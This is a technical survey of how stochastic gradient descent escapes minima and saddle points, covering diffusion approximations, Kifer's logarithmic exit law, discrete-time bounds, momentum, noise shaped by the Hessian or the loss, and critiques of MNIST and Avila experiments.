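Li and Wang approximate SGD by a diffusion whose noise they switch off outside a large ball, and prove that the error stays of order η² for all time. The expected loss must be strongly convex, though the loss of each batch need not be, and every batch gradient must push SGD back inwards far from the centre. Strong convexity is needed only in the region that SGD visits, so the result also applies near a local minimum if SGD stays there. For general losses on a bounded set, their approximation holds up to times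 of order log(1/η). Small errors can grow exponentially where the loss curves down, so the error at time T may be of order η²e^(cT), which is small only while T is below a multiple of log(1/η). At η = 0.05 that logarithm is about 3. Times of this order are long enough to study how SGD leaves a saddle, but not how it climbs out of a basin.

Better proofs could not remove these restrictions entirely. Feng and colleagues observe that SGD can settle into different long-run distributions near different minima, whereas the diffusion can get from any point to any other. In that case, the diffusion cannot approximate SGD uniformly.

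One of their numerical examples shows the difference. The loss is F(x) = x²/2 − x/2, with its minimum at ½, and each gradient has an error of +½ or −½ with equal probability. Each step of SGD then moves x a fraction η of the way towards either 0 or 1, so if x starts between 0 and 1, it stays there forever. The matching diffusion has noise variance ¼ and must climb a barrier of height ⅛ to reach either end, so its exit time has exponent 2 × ⅛ / (¼η) = 1/η. At η = 0.05 the exponential factor is e²⁰, about 5 × 10⁸, so the exit time is long but finite. The same paper confirms second-order accuracy in this example at time 5, using 100 million simulated runs for each step size. An approximation can therefore be very accurate for averages over a moderate time and still be wrong about whether an exit ever happens.

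The double well behaves the same way if the noise is weak. Its slope between −1 and 0 reaches 0.385, so gradient errors that never exceed 0.3 cannot carry SGD over the barrier when the step size is small. Gradient noise from a finite data set always has a maximum size at each point. Even when this maximum is large enough for SGD to cross the barrier, the exponent can differ from the diffusion's, so researchers have to estimate large deviations for the SGD steps directly.

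### The MNIST runs

Hu and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They used a step size of 0.1 and batches of 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, both without momentum and with a momentum of 0.9. At each iteration they recorded how far the weights had moved from their starting values. They compared training and test accuracy across batch sizes after equal numbers of iterations, so networks trained with the largest batches had processed 16 times as many images as those trained with the smallest.

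In further runs they added artificial noise to large-batch training and chose its strength σ so that the distance curve resembled that of small batches. The match supports the idea that gradient noise affects how far the weights travel, but it would be stronger evidence if they had set σ from the covariance formula. That formula gives the covariance that batches of 2,048 lack relative to batches of 128 as (15/2048)Σ₀. The value of σ is also uncertain, because the preprint gives 0.0054 in the text and 0.00054 in the captions. This tenfold difference changes the variance by a factor of 100, and would change an escape exponent by the same factor if this noise were the only source.

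None of these measurements is an escape time. Training starts from the initial weights rather than a minimum, so much of the distance may come from ordinary descent. Hu and colleagues also restarted training from the best small-batch result and from the best large-batch result, which is closer to the theorem's setting. In those runs they tracked test accuracy, not whether the weights had left a basin. They did not locate any saddle or measure any barrier.

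A direct test would start many runs at one minimum and record how the logarithm of the average escape time changes with the batch size. With 60,000 examples and isotropic noise, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 should multiply the exponent by 16.5. An exponent of 5 would become 83, raising the exponential factor from about 150 to about 10³⁶, so runs with the larger batch size would practically never leave a basin that is quite easy to leave with the smaller one.

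The other MNIST experiment, in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, varied the ratio of step size to batch size. It used four-layer networks, 180 epochs of training and ten runs for each of three ratios. Runs with the same ratio but different step sizes ended at minima with very similar curvature, as measured by the size of the Hessian. The diffusion predicts this even without any escape. Its temperature depends on η/m, and an epoch of M/m steps lasts Mη/m units of time, so equal ratios give the same process at the same speed per epoch. Runs with a larger ratio moved to flatter regions sooner. Either faster escapes over barriers or faster movement along the floor of a single connected valley would produce this pattern.

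## Leaving the saddle itself: a logarithmic time

The Eyring–Kramers formula does not apply to a process that starts at a saddle point, because there is no barrier to climb. The quasi-potential, measured from the saddle, is zero at any point that gradient flow reaches after an arbitrarily small push. Pushing the process a distance δ from the saddle takes noise energy of at most a constant times δ², which can be made as small as one likes, and gradient flow then reaches the point without further noise. The escape time therefore has no exponential factor, and large-deviation theory gives only that η log E[τ] tends to zero.

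The exit time in this section is the time to leave a neighbourhood of the saddle on any side, not the much longer mean time to reach one chosen minimum.

### The linear model

Along a direction in which the loss curves down with curvature −γ, the drift near the saddle is approximately γX. With unit noise, the diffusion becomes

dX = γX ds + √η dB, X(0) = 0.

Multiplying by e^(−γs) removes the drift and leaves d(e^(−γs)X) = √η e^(−γs) dB. The solution is therefore

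X(s) = √η e^(γs) ∫₀ˢ e^(−γu) dB(u).

The integral has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance (1 − e^(−2γs))/(2γ). It settles down within a time of a few multiples of 1/γ, because the drift has less time to magnify the noise that arrives later. After that, X(s) ≈ √(η/(2γ)) N e^(γs), where N is a standard normal variable. Early noise supplies a displacement of order √η, and the instability multiplies it. Setting |X| = r gives the exit time

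τ ≈ (1/(2γ)) log(2γr²/η) + (1/γ) log(1/|N|).

For γ = r = 1 and η = 0.05, the first term is 1.84 units of time, or 37 steps. The second term adds 0.64 on average, and the exact mean exit time of the linear model is 2.47, or 49 steps. In the double well, where γ is also 1 at the top of the barrier, going from one minimum to the other takes about 2 million steps at the same step size.

| Step size η | First term, ½ log(2/η) | Mean exit time | Mean number of steps | Steps to cross the double well's barrier |
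|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.72 | 9 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 2.11 | 21 | 6,600 |
| 0.05 | 1.84 | 2.47 | 49 | 2.0 million |
| 0.025 | 2.19 | 2.82 | 113 | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Each halving of the step size adds 0.35 to the exit time. The number of steps slightly more than doubles, mainly because each step covers half as much time.

We can check the linear model directly on SGD. With gradient noise of unit variance, each step multiplies x by 1 + ηγ and adds noise of variance η². After k steps from zero, the variance is η[(1 + ηγ)^(2k) − 1]/(2γ + ηγ²). For γ = 1 and η = 0.05, the standard deviation reaches 1 after about 38 steps, compared with about 37 for the diffusion.

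The exit time also varies much less from run to run than a barrier-crossing time. Its standard deviation is about 1.1/γ for any small η, so it shrinks relative to the mean as η decreases, whereas for barrier crossing the standard deviation equals the mean. Long delays happen when the early noise cancels and leaves N close to zero. At η = 0.05, about 3 per cent of runs need more than 100 steps.

### Kifer's theorem

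Yuri Kifer proved the general law in 1981, and Hu and colleagues apply it to the diffusion for SGD. Let D be a bounded region with a smooth boundary, containing the saddle and no other stationary point. Suppose that no curvature at the saddle is zero and that the noise acts in every direction throughout D. Let γ₁ be the largest downward curvature, so that −γ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. For a start at the saddle, the exit time τ from D satisfies

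E[τ] / log(1/η) → 1/(2γ₁) as η → 0.

The expected number of steps is E[τ]/η, or approximately (1/(2γ₁)) η⁻¹ log(1/η). The limit doesn't depend on the size of D or the strength of the noise, which change the exit time only by a bounded amount, as r does in the linear model. Such amounts still matter in practice, since log(1/η) is only about 3 at η = 0.05.

Yuri Bakhtin and others later found the bounded terms too. *Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts* (2025) uses this refinement for a system of interacting particles whose average position starts exactly at a saddle. Computing the bounded terms also requires the time that noiseless descent takes to reach the boundary from a small distance u from the saddle, which is (1/γ₁) log(1/u) plus a constant. In the double well with the boundary at ±0.5, the constant is −0.55. At η = 0.05, the mean exit time from the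 top is then about 1.9, or 39 steps.

The same limit holds on the stable manifold, the set of points from which gradient flow converges to the saddle. In the two-parameter double well this is the line x = 0. From any other point of D, gradient flow leaves the region by itself after some time θ, and the mean exit time tends to θ as η → 0, with no logarithm. (A local maximum has no stable manifold, so there the logarithmic law applies only to the maximum itself.)

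The difference between these two cases is less sharp at a fixed step size, because noise can speed up the exit even when the process starts off the stable manifold. Suppose it starts at a distance of 0.01 from the manifold, with γ = r = 1. Without noise, it would take log 100, or 4.6 units of time, to exit. At η = 0.05, the noise soon produces a displacement of about 0.16, much larger than the initial 0.01, and the mean exit time is about 2.5.

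### Which way the process leaves

As η → 0, nearly all exits happen along the direction of fastest growth. If only one direction has curvature −γ₁, two descent curves leave the saddle along it, one on each side, and the process exits D near one of the two points where these curves meet the boundary. If the process starts exactly at the saddle, each side has probability one half in the limit because the early noise is symmetric. If q directions share the curvature −γ₁, the exits spread over a surface of dimension q − 1 in the boundary.

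The concentration can be slow. Suppose a second unstable direction has a smaller growth rate γ₂. By the time the fastest direction has grown from √η to order 1, the second has grown to about

η^((1 − γ₂/γ₁)/2).

For γ₂ = γ₁/2 this is η^(1/4), which is 0.47 at η = 0.05 and still 0.1 at η = 0.0001. So at ordinary step sizes the process may leave well to the side of the predicted points.

### When noise misses the unstable direction

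Kifer's theorem requires noise in every direction, and the result can change if the unstable direction has none. For example, if the loss is −x²/2 + y²/2 and the noise acts only on y, a process that starts at x = 0 stays at x = 0 forever, so it never leaves the saddle along the unstable direction.

Higher-order terms in the loss can carry noise from one direction to another. Adding −xy² to the loss changes the drift in x to x + y². The noise in y keeps y² at about η/2, which pushes x to the right by order η, and the instability then magnifies this displacement. The time to reach a fixed small distance is about log(1/η), twice the usual ½ log(1/η), and the process always leaves on the right.

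*Random attractors and nonergodic attractors for diffusions with degeneracies* (2025) treats a saddle at a corner of the domain, with noise that degenerates at the edges. A process that starts a small distance x from an edge typically takes about |log x|/λ₊ to leave along the unstable direction, where λ₊ is the growth rate. The logarithm here contains the starting distance instead of the noise level.

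Randomised coordinate descent, which updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time, has no noise at the saddle because every component of the gradient is zero there. It can still escape from nearby points, and *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) proves that it does so with probability one from almost every starting point.

### Several saddles on the way down

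A descent can pass several saddles before it reaches a minimum. Hu and Li (2017), in *On the fast convergence of random perturbations of the gradient flow*, bound the total time for the diffusion. They consider a region with one minimum x* and k saddles at different heights, and start the process above the highest saddle. Let T be the time until the loss comes within a fixed small amount of F(x*), and let γ₁ now be a lower bound on the largest downward curvature at every saddle. With probability close to one the process reaches the minimum, and conditional on this,

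lim E[T]/log(1/η) ≤ k/(2γ₁) as η → 0.

The proof divides the descent by levels of the loss, with one level slightly above and one slightly below each saddle's height F(Oᵢ). Between the lower level of one saddle and the upper level of the next, the gradient's length is at least some positive κ, so the loss falls at a rate of at least κ² and the process crosses in a bounded time. Between the two levels around a saddle, the process either stays away from the saddle and again crosses in a bounded time, or enters a neighbourhood of the saddle. In the second case, it leaves the neighbourhood within about (1/(2γ₁)) log(1/η) and comes out below the lower level. Adding at most k of these logarithmic delays gives the bound.

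The process can enter the neighbourhood at any point, so Hu and Li need a version of Kifer's theorem that holds for all starting points at once. They divide the neighbourhood into bands by distance from the stable manifold, the first from √η to η^(1/4), the next from η^(1/4) to η^(1/8), and so on. The coefficient of log(1/η) in their bound halves from one band to the next.

Hu and Li call their region the basin of x*, but it must be larger than a basin in the sense used so far, because it contains saddles, and gradient flow started at a saddle stays there. The process must also be able to reach x* from both sides of each saddle. In a double well, the two sides lead to different minima, so the logarithmic bound covers only the time to reach either minimum, not a particular one.

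Without noise, gradient flow can take much longer to pass a chain of saddles. If it starts at a distance δ from the first saddle's stable manifold, it takes t₁ = (1/γ) log(r/δ) to leave. In that time, coordinates in which the loss curves upward with curvature L shrink by a factor e^(−Lt₁). If one of them is the unstable coordinate at the next saddle, the flow arrives much closer to that saddle's stable manifold and takes (1 + L/γ)t₁ to leave. For L = γ, the time doubles at every saddle, so if the first takes 2.3 units of time, the tenth takes about 1,200. Noise prevents this by keeping each coordinate from shrinking below order √η. At η = 0.05 and γ = 1, every saddle in the chain takes about 2 units.

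Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, prove that noiseless gradient descent can take exponentially long, even with fairly natural random starting points and non-pathological losses. Gradient descent with added perturbations finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time. Whether escape takes logarithmic or exponential time therefore depends on the noise, although noiseless descent can also be fast from a good start. Dixit, Gürbüzbalaban and Bajwa (2020), in *Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points*, start noiseless descent on the surface of a small ball around the saddle. If the starting point has a large enough component in the unstable directions, approximate gradient-descent paths leave the ball after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the inverse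 radius.

### What the saddle conditions exclude

The strict-saddle property of Hu and Li requires that at every point either the gradient has at least a fixed length, the smallest curvature is at most −γ₁, or all curvatures are at least γ₁. This rules out saddles where the function decreases only through third- or higher-order terms, for which the linear model has no growth rate.

They also require every curvature at a saddle, upward or downward, to be at least a fixed size. This "strong saddle" condition excludes connected sets of saddle points, because the loss has zero curvature along such a set. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) describes such sets as common in networks with more parameters than they need, and proves that SGD with step sizes shrinking like a power of 1/n avoids whole sets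 of strict saddles with probability one. Earlier theorems by Pemantle and by Brandière and Duflo required all curvatures to be non-zero. All these theorems concern where SGD ends up and give no exit time for a constant step size.

Hu and Li's proof also makes a third assumption, that a twice-differentiable change of coordinates makes the flow near the saddle exactly linear. Such a change exists if no growth rate equals a sum of two or more of the rates, counted with repetition. Hu and Li acknowledge that this non-resonance condition may fail in machine learning. It fails for the two-parameter double well, where the rates are 1 and −1 and 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. A smooth change of coordinates still exists there because the two parameters move independently, so the condition is not necessary.

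### Bounds for the algorithm

Hu and colleagues state that their result does not prove an exit time of order η⁻¹ log(1/η) for SGD, because they prove the diffusion approximation only up to a fixed time. Others have proved bounds for the discrete algorithm, but with larger constants.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, add a random vector of length one to each stochastic gradient so that every direction has noise. (Natural gradient noise also suffices if it has enough variance in every direction.) For a bounded loss with a version of the strict-saddle property, they prove that this form of SGD comes within about √η of some local minimum within O(η⁻²) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

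For a single saddle, Ge and colleagues show that the expected loss falls by an amount of order η within at most order η⁻¹ steps, again up to logarithms. This is nearly the same dependence on η as in Kifer's theorem, though a fall of order η corresponds to a distance of only about √η. The loss therefore falls by at least order η² per step on average, so a bounded loss can keep falling for at most order η⁻² steps, which bounds the total time to reach a minimum. This bound omits a factor polynomial in the number of parameters d, with a power of at least eight according to a later paper by Fang, Lin and Zhang. Hu and colleagues quote the total of η⁻² as the time to leave one saddle, and conclude that their own rate is much faster.

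*How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reduced this dependence to powers of log d. Its theorem concerns perturbed gradient descent, which uses exact gradients and adds its own noise, so it does not cover ordinary SGD. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) covers both exact and stochastic gradients, with Gaussian noise added at each step.

The closest counterpart to Kifer's theorem for SGD comes from Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*. They start SGD at a point where the smallest curvature is at most −δ₂ and bound the time to leave a small ball around it. The time is at most a number of rounds, each lasting

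K = (2/(ηδ₂)) log(24√d/η) steps.

The number of rounds depends only on the acceptable failure probability. For η = 0.05, δ₂ = 1 and d = 1, a round has 247 steps, and a failure probability of 1 per cent requires 13 rounds, or about 3,200 steps, compared with about 50 in the linear model. The theorem formally needs a much smaller step size, so this comparison only illustrates the size of its constants. Raising d from one to a million roughly doubles the length of a round.

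The proof compares two copies of SGD that use the same random data but start a small distance apart in the most unstable direction. Much of the noise cancels in the difference between them, which grows by a factor of about 1 + ηδ₂ per step. Within K steps the difference would become larger than the ball, so at least one copy very probably leaves. The starting points from which SGD is likely to stay must therefore form a thin set. The first step of SGD lands outside this set with probability at least 3/4, and from there SGD leaves during the round with probability at least 0.4. SGD therefore leaves in each round with probability at least 0.3, and the chance that it has not left after n rounds is at most 0.7ⁿ.

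The first step needs what Fang and colleagues call dispersive noise. A noise vector of length at most σ is dispersive if it has probability at most 1/4 of falling in any set thinner than σ/(4√d) in some direction. Gaussian noise of matching variance is dispersive, as is noise spread evenly over a ball. Gradient errors of +1 or −1 with equal probability are not dispersive, because a single value has probability 1/2, but SGD with such errors still leaves the saddle of a quadratic loss. For other kinds of noise, they propose adding a Gaussian vector once per round.

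Their bound on the total time uses an accuracy a instead of a distance from a minimum. SGD must reach a point where the gradient's norm is at most a and every curvature is at least −√(ρa), up to constants, where ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. With η of order a^(3/2), this takes on the order of a^(−3.5) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Fang and colleagues report a concurrent bound of order a^(−4) for SGD with added noise.

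| Result | Process | One saddle, in steps | Total, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kifer, applied by Hu and colleagues | Diffusion | (1/(2γ₁)) η⁻¹ log(1/η), as a limit | not covered |
| Hu and Li | Diffusion | the same, as an upper bound | (k/(2γ₁)) η⁻¹ log(1/η) for k saddles |
| Ge and colleagues | SGD with noise in every direction | order η⁻¹ for a fall in loss of order η | order η⁻² |
| Fang and colleagues | SGD with dispersive noise | a multiple of (2/(ηδ₂)) log(24√d/η) | order a^(−3.5) for accuracy a |

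The totals in the last column are derived under different assumptions. Hu and Li fix the loss and the number of saddles and let η tend to zero. Ge et al. and Fang et al. do not need to know the number of saddles, and their bounds must allow for long stretches of slow descent.

Ge and colleagues also tested noisy SGD on a tensor problem, where the aim is to recover ten hidden components. With an objective that has the strict-saddle property, it always converged within 10,000 iterations. With the more obvious objective, the reconstruction error, it sometimes failed to converge in that time and often improved little for long periods. They suspect that saddles without significant negative curvature caused the slow progress, but did not measure the curvature during those periods.

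### Small initial weights in deep networks

Neural networks with very small initial weights start near a stationary point at zero, and their depth can affect whether the escape time is logarithmic. Suppose r layers each have a single weight of the same size w, and the loss near zero is −Γwʳ/r, where Γ measures the strength of the training signal. Gradient flow then follows w′ = Γw^(r−1). For r = 1, the escape time stays bounded as the initial weight w₀ shrinks. For r = 2, it is about (1/Γ) log(1/w₀), as at an ordinary saddle. For r ≥ 3, it grows like w₀^(−(r−2))/Γ, because the Hessian at zero vanishes.

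*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives three regimes for nonlinear networks under gradient flow. An integer called the critical depth determines how the escape time scales with the size of the initial weights. A stronger signal shortens the time proportionally but doesn't change the exponent. Width, additional depth and the choice of activation function affect the scaling only through the critical depth and the signal strength. In a test on finite-width networks, the theory closely predicted escape times at several initial scales after one constant was fitted at a single scale. The escapes are noiseless, so their times depend on the initial weights and not on the step size or the batch.

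### Momentum

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous move to each new one. It keeps the escape time logarithmic but changes the growth rate. Near a saddle with downward curvature γ, SGD with momentum follows

x_(k+1) = x_k + β(x_k − x_(k−1)) + ηγx_k + noise,

and a small displacement eventually grows by a factor 1 + g per step, where g is the positive solution of

g² + (1 − β − ηγ)g − ηγ = 0.

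For η = 0.05, γ = 1 and β = 0.9, the solution is g = 0.2, compared with 0.05 without momentum. If the iterate starts from rest at the saddle with unit gradient noise, its standard deviation reaches 1 within 10 steps instead of 38.

This gain comes from a larger effective step size. If ηγ is much smaller than (1 − β)², then g is about ηγ/(1 − β), the same as for plain SGD with step size η/(1 − β). In the example, that step size would be 0.5, and plain SGD would have a growth rate of 50 per cent per step, compared with 20 per cent for momentum. If β is so close to 1 that (1 − β)² is much smaller than ηγ, then g is about √(ηγ). For ηγ = 0.0001, this is about 1 per cent per step, a hundred times the rate of plain SGD with the same η.

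## When the noise depends on place and direction

The strength of SGD's noise generally varies with direction and position. This changes the quasi-potential, and therefore the exponent of the escape time. Two minima behind equally high barriers can then have exponentially different escape times, and SGD can spend most of its time at a minimum that is not the lowest.

### Three solved cases

With the noise term √η Σ(x)^(1/2) dB, the quasi-potential solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

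½∇U·Σ∇U = ∇F·∇U.

Three kinds of noise have simple solutions, which one can check by substitution.

| Noise covariance Σ | Loss F | Quasi-potential U |
|---|---|---|
| σ²I, isotropic | any, within the basin of x* | 2[F(x) − F(x*)]/σ² |
| H, the Hessian | quadratic well ½xᵀHx | \|x\|² |
| cF, proportional to the loss | any positive loss of one parameter, within the basin | (2/c) log[F(x)/F(x*)] |

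In the quadratic well, unit isotropic noise would give U = xᵀHx. With Σ = H, U no longer depends on the curvatures, because the noise is stronger in the directions where the well is steeper. The process then has variance η/2 in every direction, so its positions form a round cloud even in a long, narrow well.

The logarithm comes from the one-parameter form of the equation, U′ = 2F′/Σ. Raising the loss by a small amount takes 2/Σ times that amount of noise energy, so climbing takes less energy where the noise is stronger. If Σ is proportional to F, each doubling of the loss takes the same energy.

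For a quadratic well and noise with any constant covariance, the solution is U = ½xᵀC⁻¹x, where the matrix C satisfies HC + CH = Σ. The formula holds even when the noise and the well have different principal axes.

### What SGD minimises in the long run

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function*, use the Hamilton–Jacobi equation to compare isotropic and anisotropic noise with the same total variance. Their loss is x₁² + x₂², the region is the unit disc, and the noise has variance μ along x₁ and 2 − μ along x₂. The quasi-potential is

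U = 2x₁²/μ + 2x₂²/(2 − μ).

Its lowest value on the circle is 2/μ for μ ≥ 1, so putting nearly all the noise into one direction almost halves the exponent from its value of 2 at μ = 1. But the process must be able to exit in that direction. If the only exit were on the x₂ axis, raising μ from 1 to 1.5 would double the exponent from 2 to 4.

In a simulation with time steps of 0.01 and η/m = 0.1, where m is the batch size, the process with μ = 1.9999 left the disc within 140,000 steps, while the isotropic process did not. Their mean exit times should be about 300,000 and 600 million steps respectively, so these runs are consistent with the theory, but one run of each is too few to measure an exponent.

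The quasi-potential also determines where the process spends its time. With a single minimum, the stationary density behaves like exp(−U/η) to leading exponential order. With several minima, each well has its own U, and the rates of crossing between wells determine how much to add to each one to form the global quasi-potential. As η tends to zero, the stationary density concentrates at the lowest point of the global quasi-potential. In this sense, Hu, Zhu and colleagues describe SGD as minimising the quasi-potential rather than the loss.

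Their two-dimensional example has two round wells of radius 1, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The loss is the squared distance from the centre inside each well and 1 everywhere else, so both minima have a loss of zero and a barrier of 1. The noise has variances μ₁ and 2 − μ₁ in the left well and μ₂ and 2 − μ₂ in the right well, with μ₁ and μ₂ between 1 and 2. The exit exponent is 2/μ₁ for the left well and 2/μ₂ for the right. For μ₁ = 1.9999 and μ₂ = 1.0001 these are about 1 and 2, so the global quasi-potential is higher by 1 at the left minimum. At η/m = 0.2, this difference favours the right well by a factor of about e⁵, or 150, ignoring prefactors. In a simulation of 22,000 steps, a process started in the left well moved to the right one, and a process started in the right well stayed there.

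As stated, the example has no stationary distribution, because the loss is flat outside the wells and the process can wander off across an infinite plane. A distant wall around both wells would fix this without changing the exponents. In practice, a training run may still end long before the process has crossed between the wells enough times to settle into the stationary distribution.

### Noise that follows the Hessian

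In neural networks, the noise covariance Σ often resembles the Hessian H. Near a minimum the mean gradient is almost zero, so Σ is approximately the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ over the training examples, divided by the batch size m. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model describes the data well, this average is close to the Fisher information, which equals the expected Hessian, so Σ ≈ H/m.

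Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, checked this relation on a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the entries of the two matrices. On Avila, a dataset of page-layout measurements from a medieval Bible, the covariance was about 1.004 H/m. The relation cannot hold for an arbitrary loss, because doubling the loss quadruples Σ but only doubles H.

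For a one-parameter quadratic well with curvature λ and m = 1, the exponent depends on both the noise and how one compares wells. The table gives the lowest quasi-potential on the boundary. Dividing it by η gives the exponent.

| Boundary of the region | Isotropic unit noise | Noise variance λ |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed height ΔF above the minimum | 2ΔF | 2ΔF/λ |
| At a fixed distance r from the minimum | λr² | r² |

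Under Hessian noise, a sharp minimum is easier to leave than a flat one of equal depth, because its well is narrower and the process has a shorter distance to travel. If the wells instead have equal width, curvature makes no difference to the exponent, because the sharper well is also deeper.

Xie and colleagues extend the equal-depth result to an escape over a saddle. Let a be the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction, and b the size of the negative curvature at the saddle. Their mean escape time is

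E[τ] ≈ (2π/b) exp[ (2mΔF/η)( s/a + (1 − s)/b ) ],

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. Doubling both a and b halves the exponent. Under isotropic noise, doubling every curvature while keeping the barrier fixed only halves the prefactor. This is the basis of their claim that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones, while gradient descent with added white noise does so only polynomially.

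The derivation assumes weak noise, a quadratic loss near the minimum and the saddle, near-equilibrium inside the well, and a single most likely path that follows eigenvectors of the Hessian. It also assumes that the noise strength is a/m for the first fraction s of the climb and b/m for the rest. With these values, U′ = 2F′/Σ gives the exponent above.

Xie and colleagues use the absolute value of the Hessian's negative eigenvalue at the saddle, because a covariance cannot have a negative eigenvalue. In one dimension, a noise variance of |F″|/m would be zero where the curvature changes sign between the minimum and the barrier top. The two constant values leave out this point. The integral of 2F′/Σ diverges there, which makes the barrier infinitely hard to cross. In the double well, the point is x = −0.577, where the slope pushes the process back towards −1. With m = 1 and η below 2/9, the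 diffusion would never get past it.

Real gradient noise need not vanish there, since its match with the Hessian is only approximate and is best near a minimum. But the exponent depends on the noise along the whole climb, and s stands in for the missing information about that noise. For the double well with m = 1, the formula gives an exponent between 0.25/η and 0.5/η.

### What the sharpness experiments measured

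Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a ten-dimensional test function with known minima and saddles, and on small networks with ten hidden units. They trained the networks on four datasets for 200 to 1,000 epochs, then restarted SGD 100 times per setting and recorded when any parameter first moved by more than 0.05. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in the batch size, in 1/η and in the inverse sharpness, with a correlation above 0.99 on the test function.

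In the network runs, the boundary was a box around the starting point, and nobody located a saddle. For a quadratic well with Σ = H/m, the exponent for leaving such a box along one axis is mr²/η, which is already linear in m and in 1/η. The straight lines therefore support the noise scaling but not the part of the formula about the saddle.

The sharpness test is also less independent than it looks. To make a minimum sharper, Xie and colleagues replaced the loss f(θ) by f(√k θ), which multiplies every curvature by k. Writing φ = √k θ turns the SGD step into

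φ → φ − kη∇f(φ; ζ),

which is SGD on the original loss with step size kη. If the region shrinks along with the well, as it did for the test function, the number of steps to escape is exactly the same in both descriptions. A straight line in 1/k thus repeats the result for 1/η. An independent test would compare different minima of one loss at the same step size.

### Escape without a stationary distribution

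Xie and colleagues assume that the process has settled into near-equilibrium inside the well. Ibayashi and Imaizumi (2021), in *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime*, avoid this assumption by using the Freidlin–Wentzell exit theorem, which only requires the process to start inside the region. They also drop the assumption that the escape path is straight. But they assume a quadratic loss throughout the region, a noise covariance of H/m, and a bound on the speed of the paths.

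Their result depends on an approximation of the quasi-potential. They first replace the noise by isotropic noise, for which the lowest value on the boundary is 2ΔF, and then divide by the square root of the largest curvature λ_max. This gives

(η/m) log E[τ] → 2ΔF/√λ_max, with an error of at most A√λ_min (√κ − 1),

where κ = λ_max/λ_min and A is a constant. The bound becomes weak when κ is large, as it usually is in neural networks.

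The square root appears because Ibayashi and Imaizumi weight the squared forcing in the action by Σ^(−1/2) instead of Σ⁻¹. This is easiest to check in a well with the same curvature λ in every direction, where κ = 1, the error term vanishes, and their formula should be exact. The noise there is isotropic with variance λ, so the correct value is 2ΔF/λ, not 2ΔF/√λ. For unequal curvatures, the solution U = |x|² gives 2ΔF/λ_max if the boundary is a level set of the loss. Their main idea still holds after this correction, because the exit theorem gives the exponential dependence on sharpness without a stationary distribution.

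Their experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, the Avila data and 100 runs per setting. The logarithm of the exit time was roughly linear in 1/η and also in λ_max^(−1/2). They varied the sharpness by the same rescaling as Xie and colleagues, so λ_max and η can affect the number of steps only through their product. If the logarithm is linear in 1/η, it must therefore also be linear in 1/λ_max. Over a limited range, a line in λ_max^(−1/2) can fit almost as well as a line in 1/λ_max, so a high correlation is not enough to distinguish the two.

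### Noise proportional to the loss

For the mean-square loss, noise near a minimum also depends on how well the network fits the data. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive the covariance

Σ(x) ≈ (2F(x)/m) H(x*).

An example with error r has loss ½r², and its gradient is r times the gradient of the network's output. The average of r² over the data is therefore 2F. Mori and colleagues assume that r² is uncorrelated with the outer product of the output gradients, whose average is approximately the Hessian. The covariance is then the product of the two averages. It agrees with H/m when 2F = 1, as for a model whose errors have unit variance.

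Along a straight path with curvature h at the minimum, the noise variance is cF with c = 2h/m. The solved case then gives

exp(U(z*)/η) = [F(z*)/F(x*)]^(m/(ηh)).

When the noise variance is proportional to the loss F, the escape time is a power of the ratio of the loss at the barrier top to the loss at the minimum, rather than an exponential of their difference. For example, suppose the double well is raised so that its minima have loss F₀ and its barrier top has loss F₀ + ¼. If the noise variance is 4F and η = 0.05, the power is 10.

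| Loss at the minimum, F₀ | Ratio of barrier top to minimum | Main factor in the escape time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 280,000 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

With constant unit noise, the factor would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, in every row. When the noise is proportional to the loss, escaping a low-loss minimum takes much longer than escaping a higher-loss one with the same barrier height.

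For n sharp directions, the full result of Mori and colleagues for the escape time is

E[τ] ≈ (2π/√(h b)) [F(z*)/F(x*)]^(m/(ηh) + 1 − n/2),

where b is again the size of the negative curvature at the saddle. They obtain it by running a clock at a speed proportional to the current loss. In this new time, the process descends log F instead of F, and its noise no longer depends on position. If all n curvatures equal h, the noise is isotropic with temperature ηh/m, and one can apply the Eyring–Kramers formula directly to log F. This gives the stated power, provided that the curvatures across the pass also equal h.

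For unequal curvatures, the proof treats log F as a sum of functions of one parameter each. But log F need not be such a sum even if F is. For example, log(1 + x² + y²) cannot be split this way. The n/2 in the power is therefore less certain for unequal curvatures than the main term, m/(ηh).

The assumptions about the noise held up fairly well in experiments. On a two-class version of MNIST, the matrix had similar eigenvalues with and without the no-correlation assumption throughout training, except for extremely small ones. In networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, two image datasets, the total noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, but not early on.

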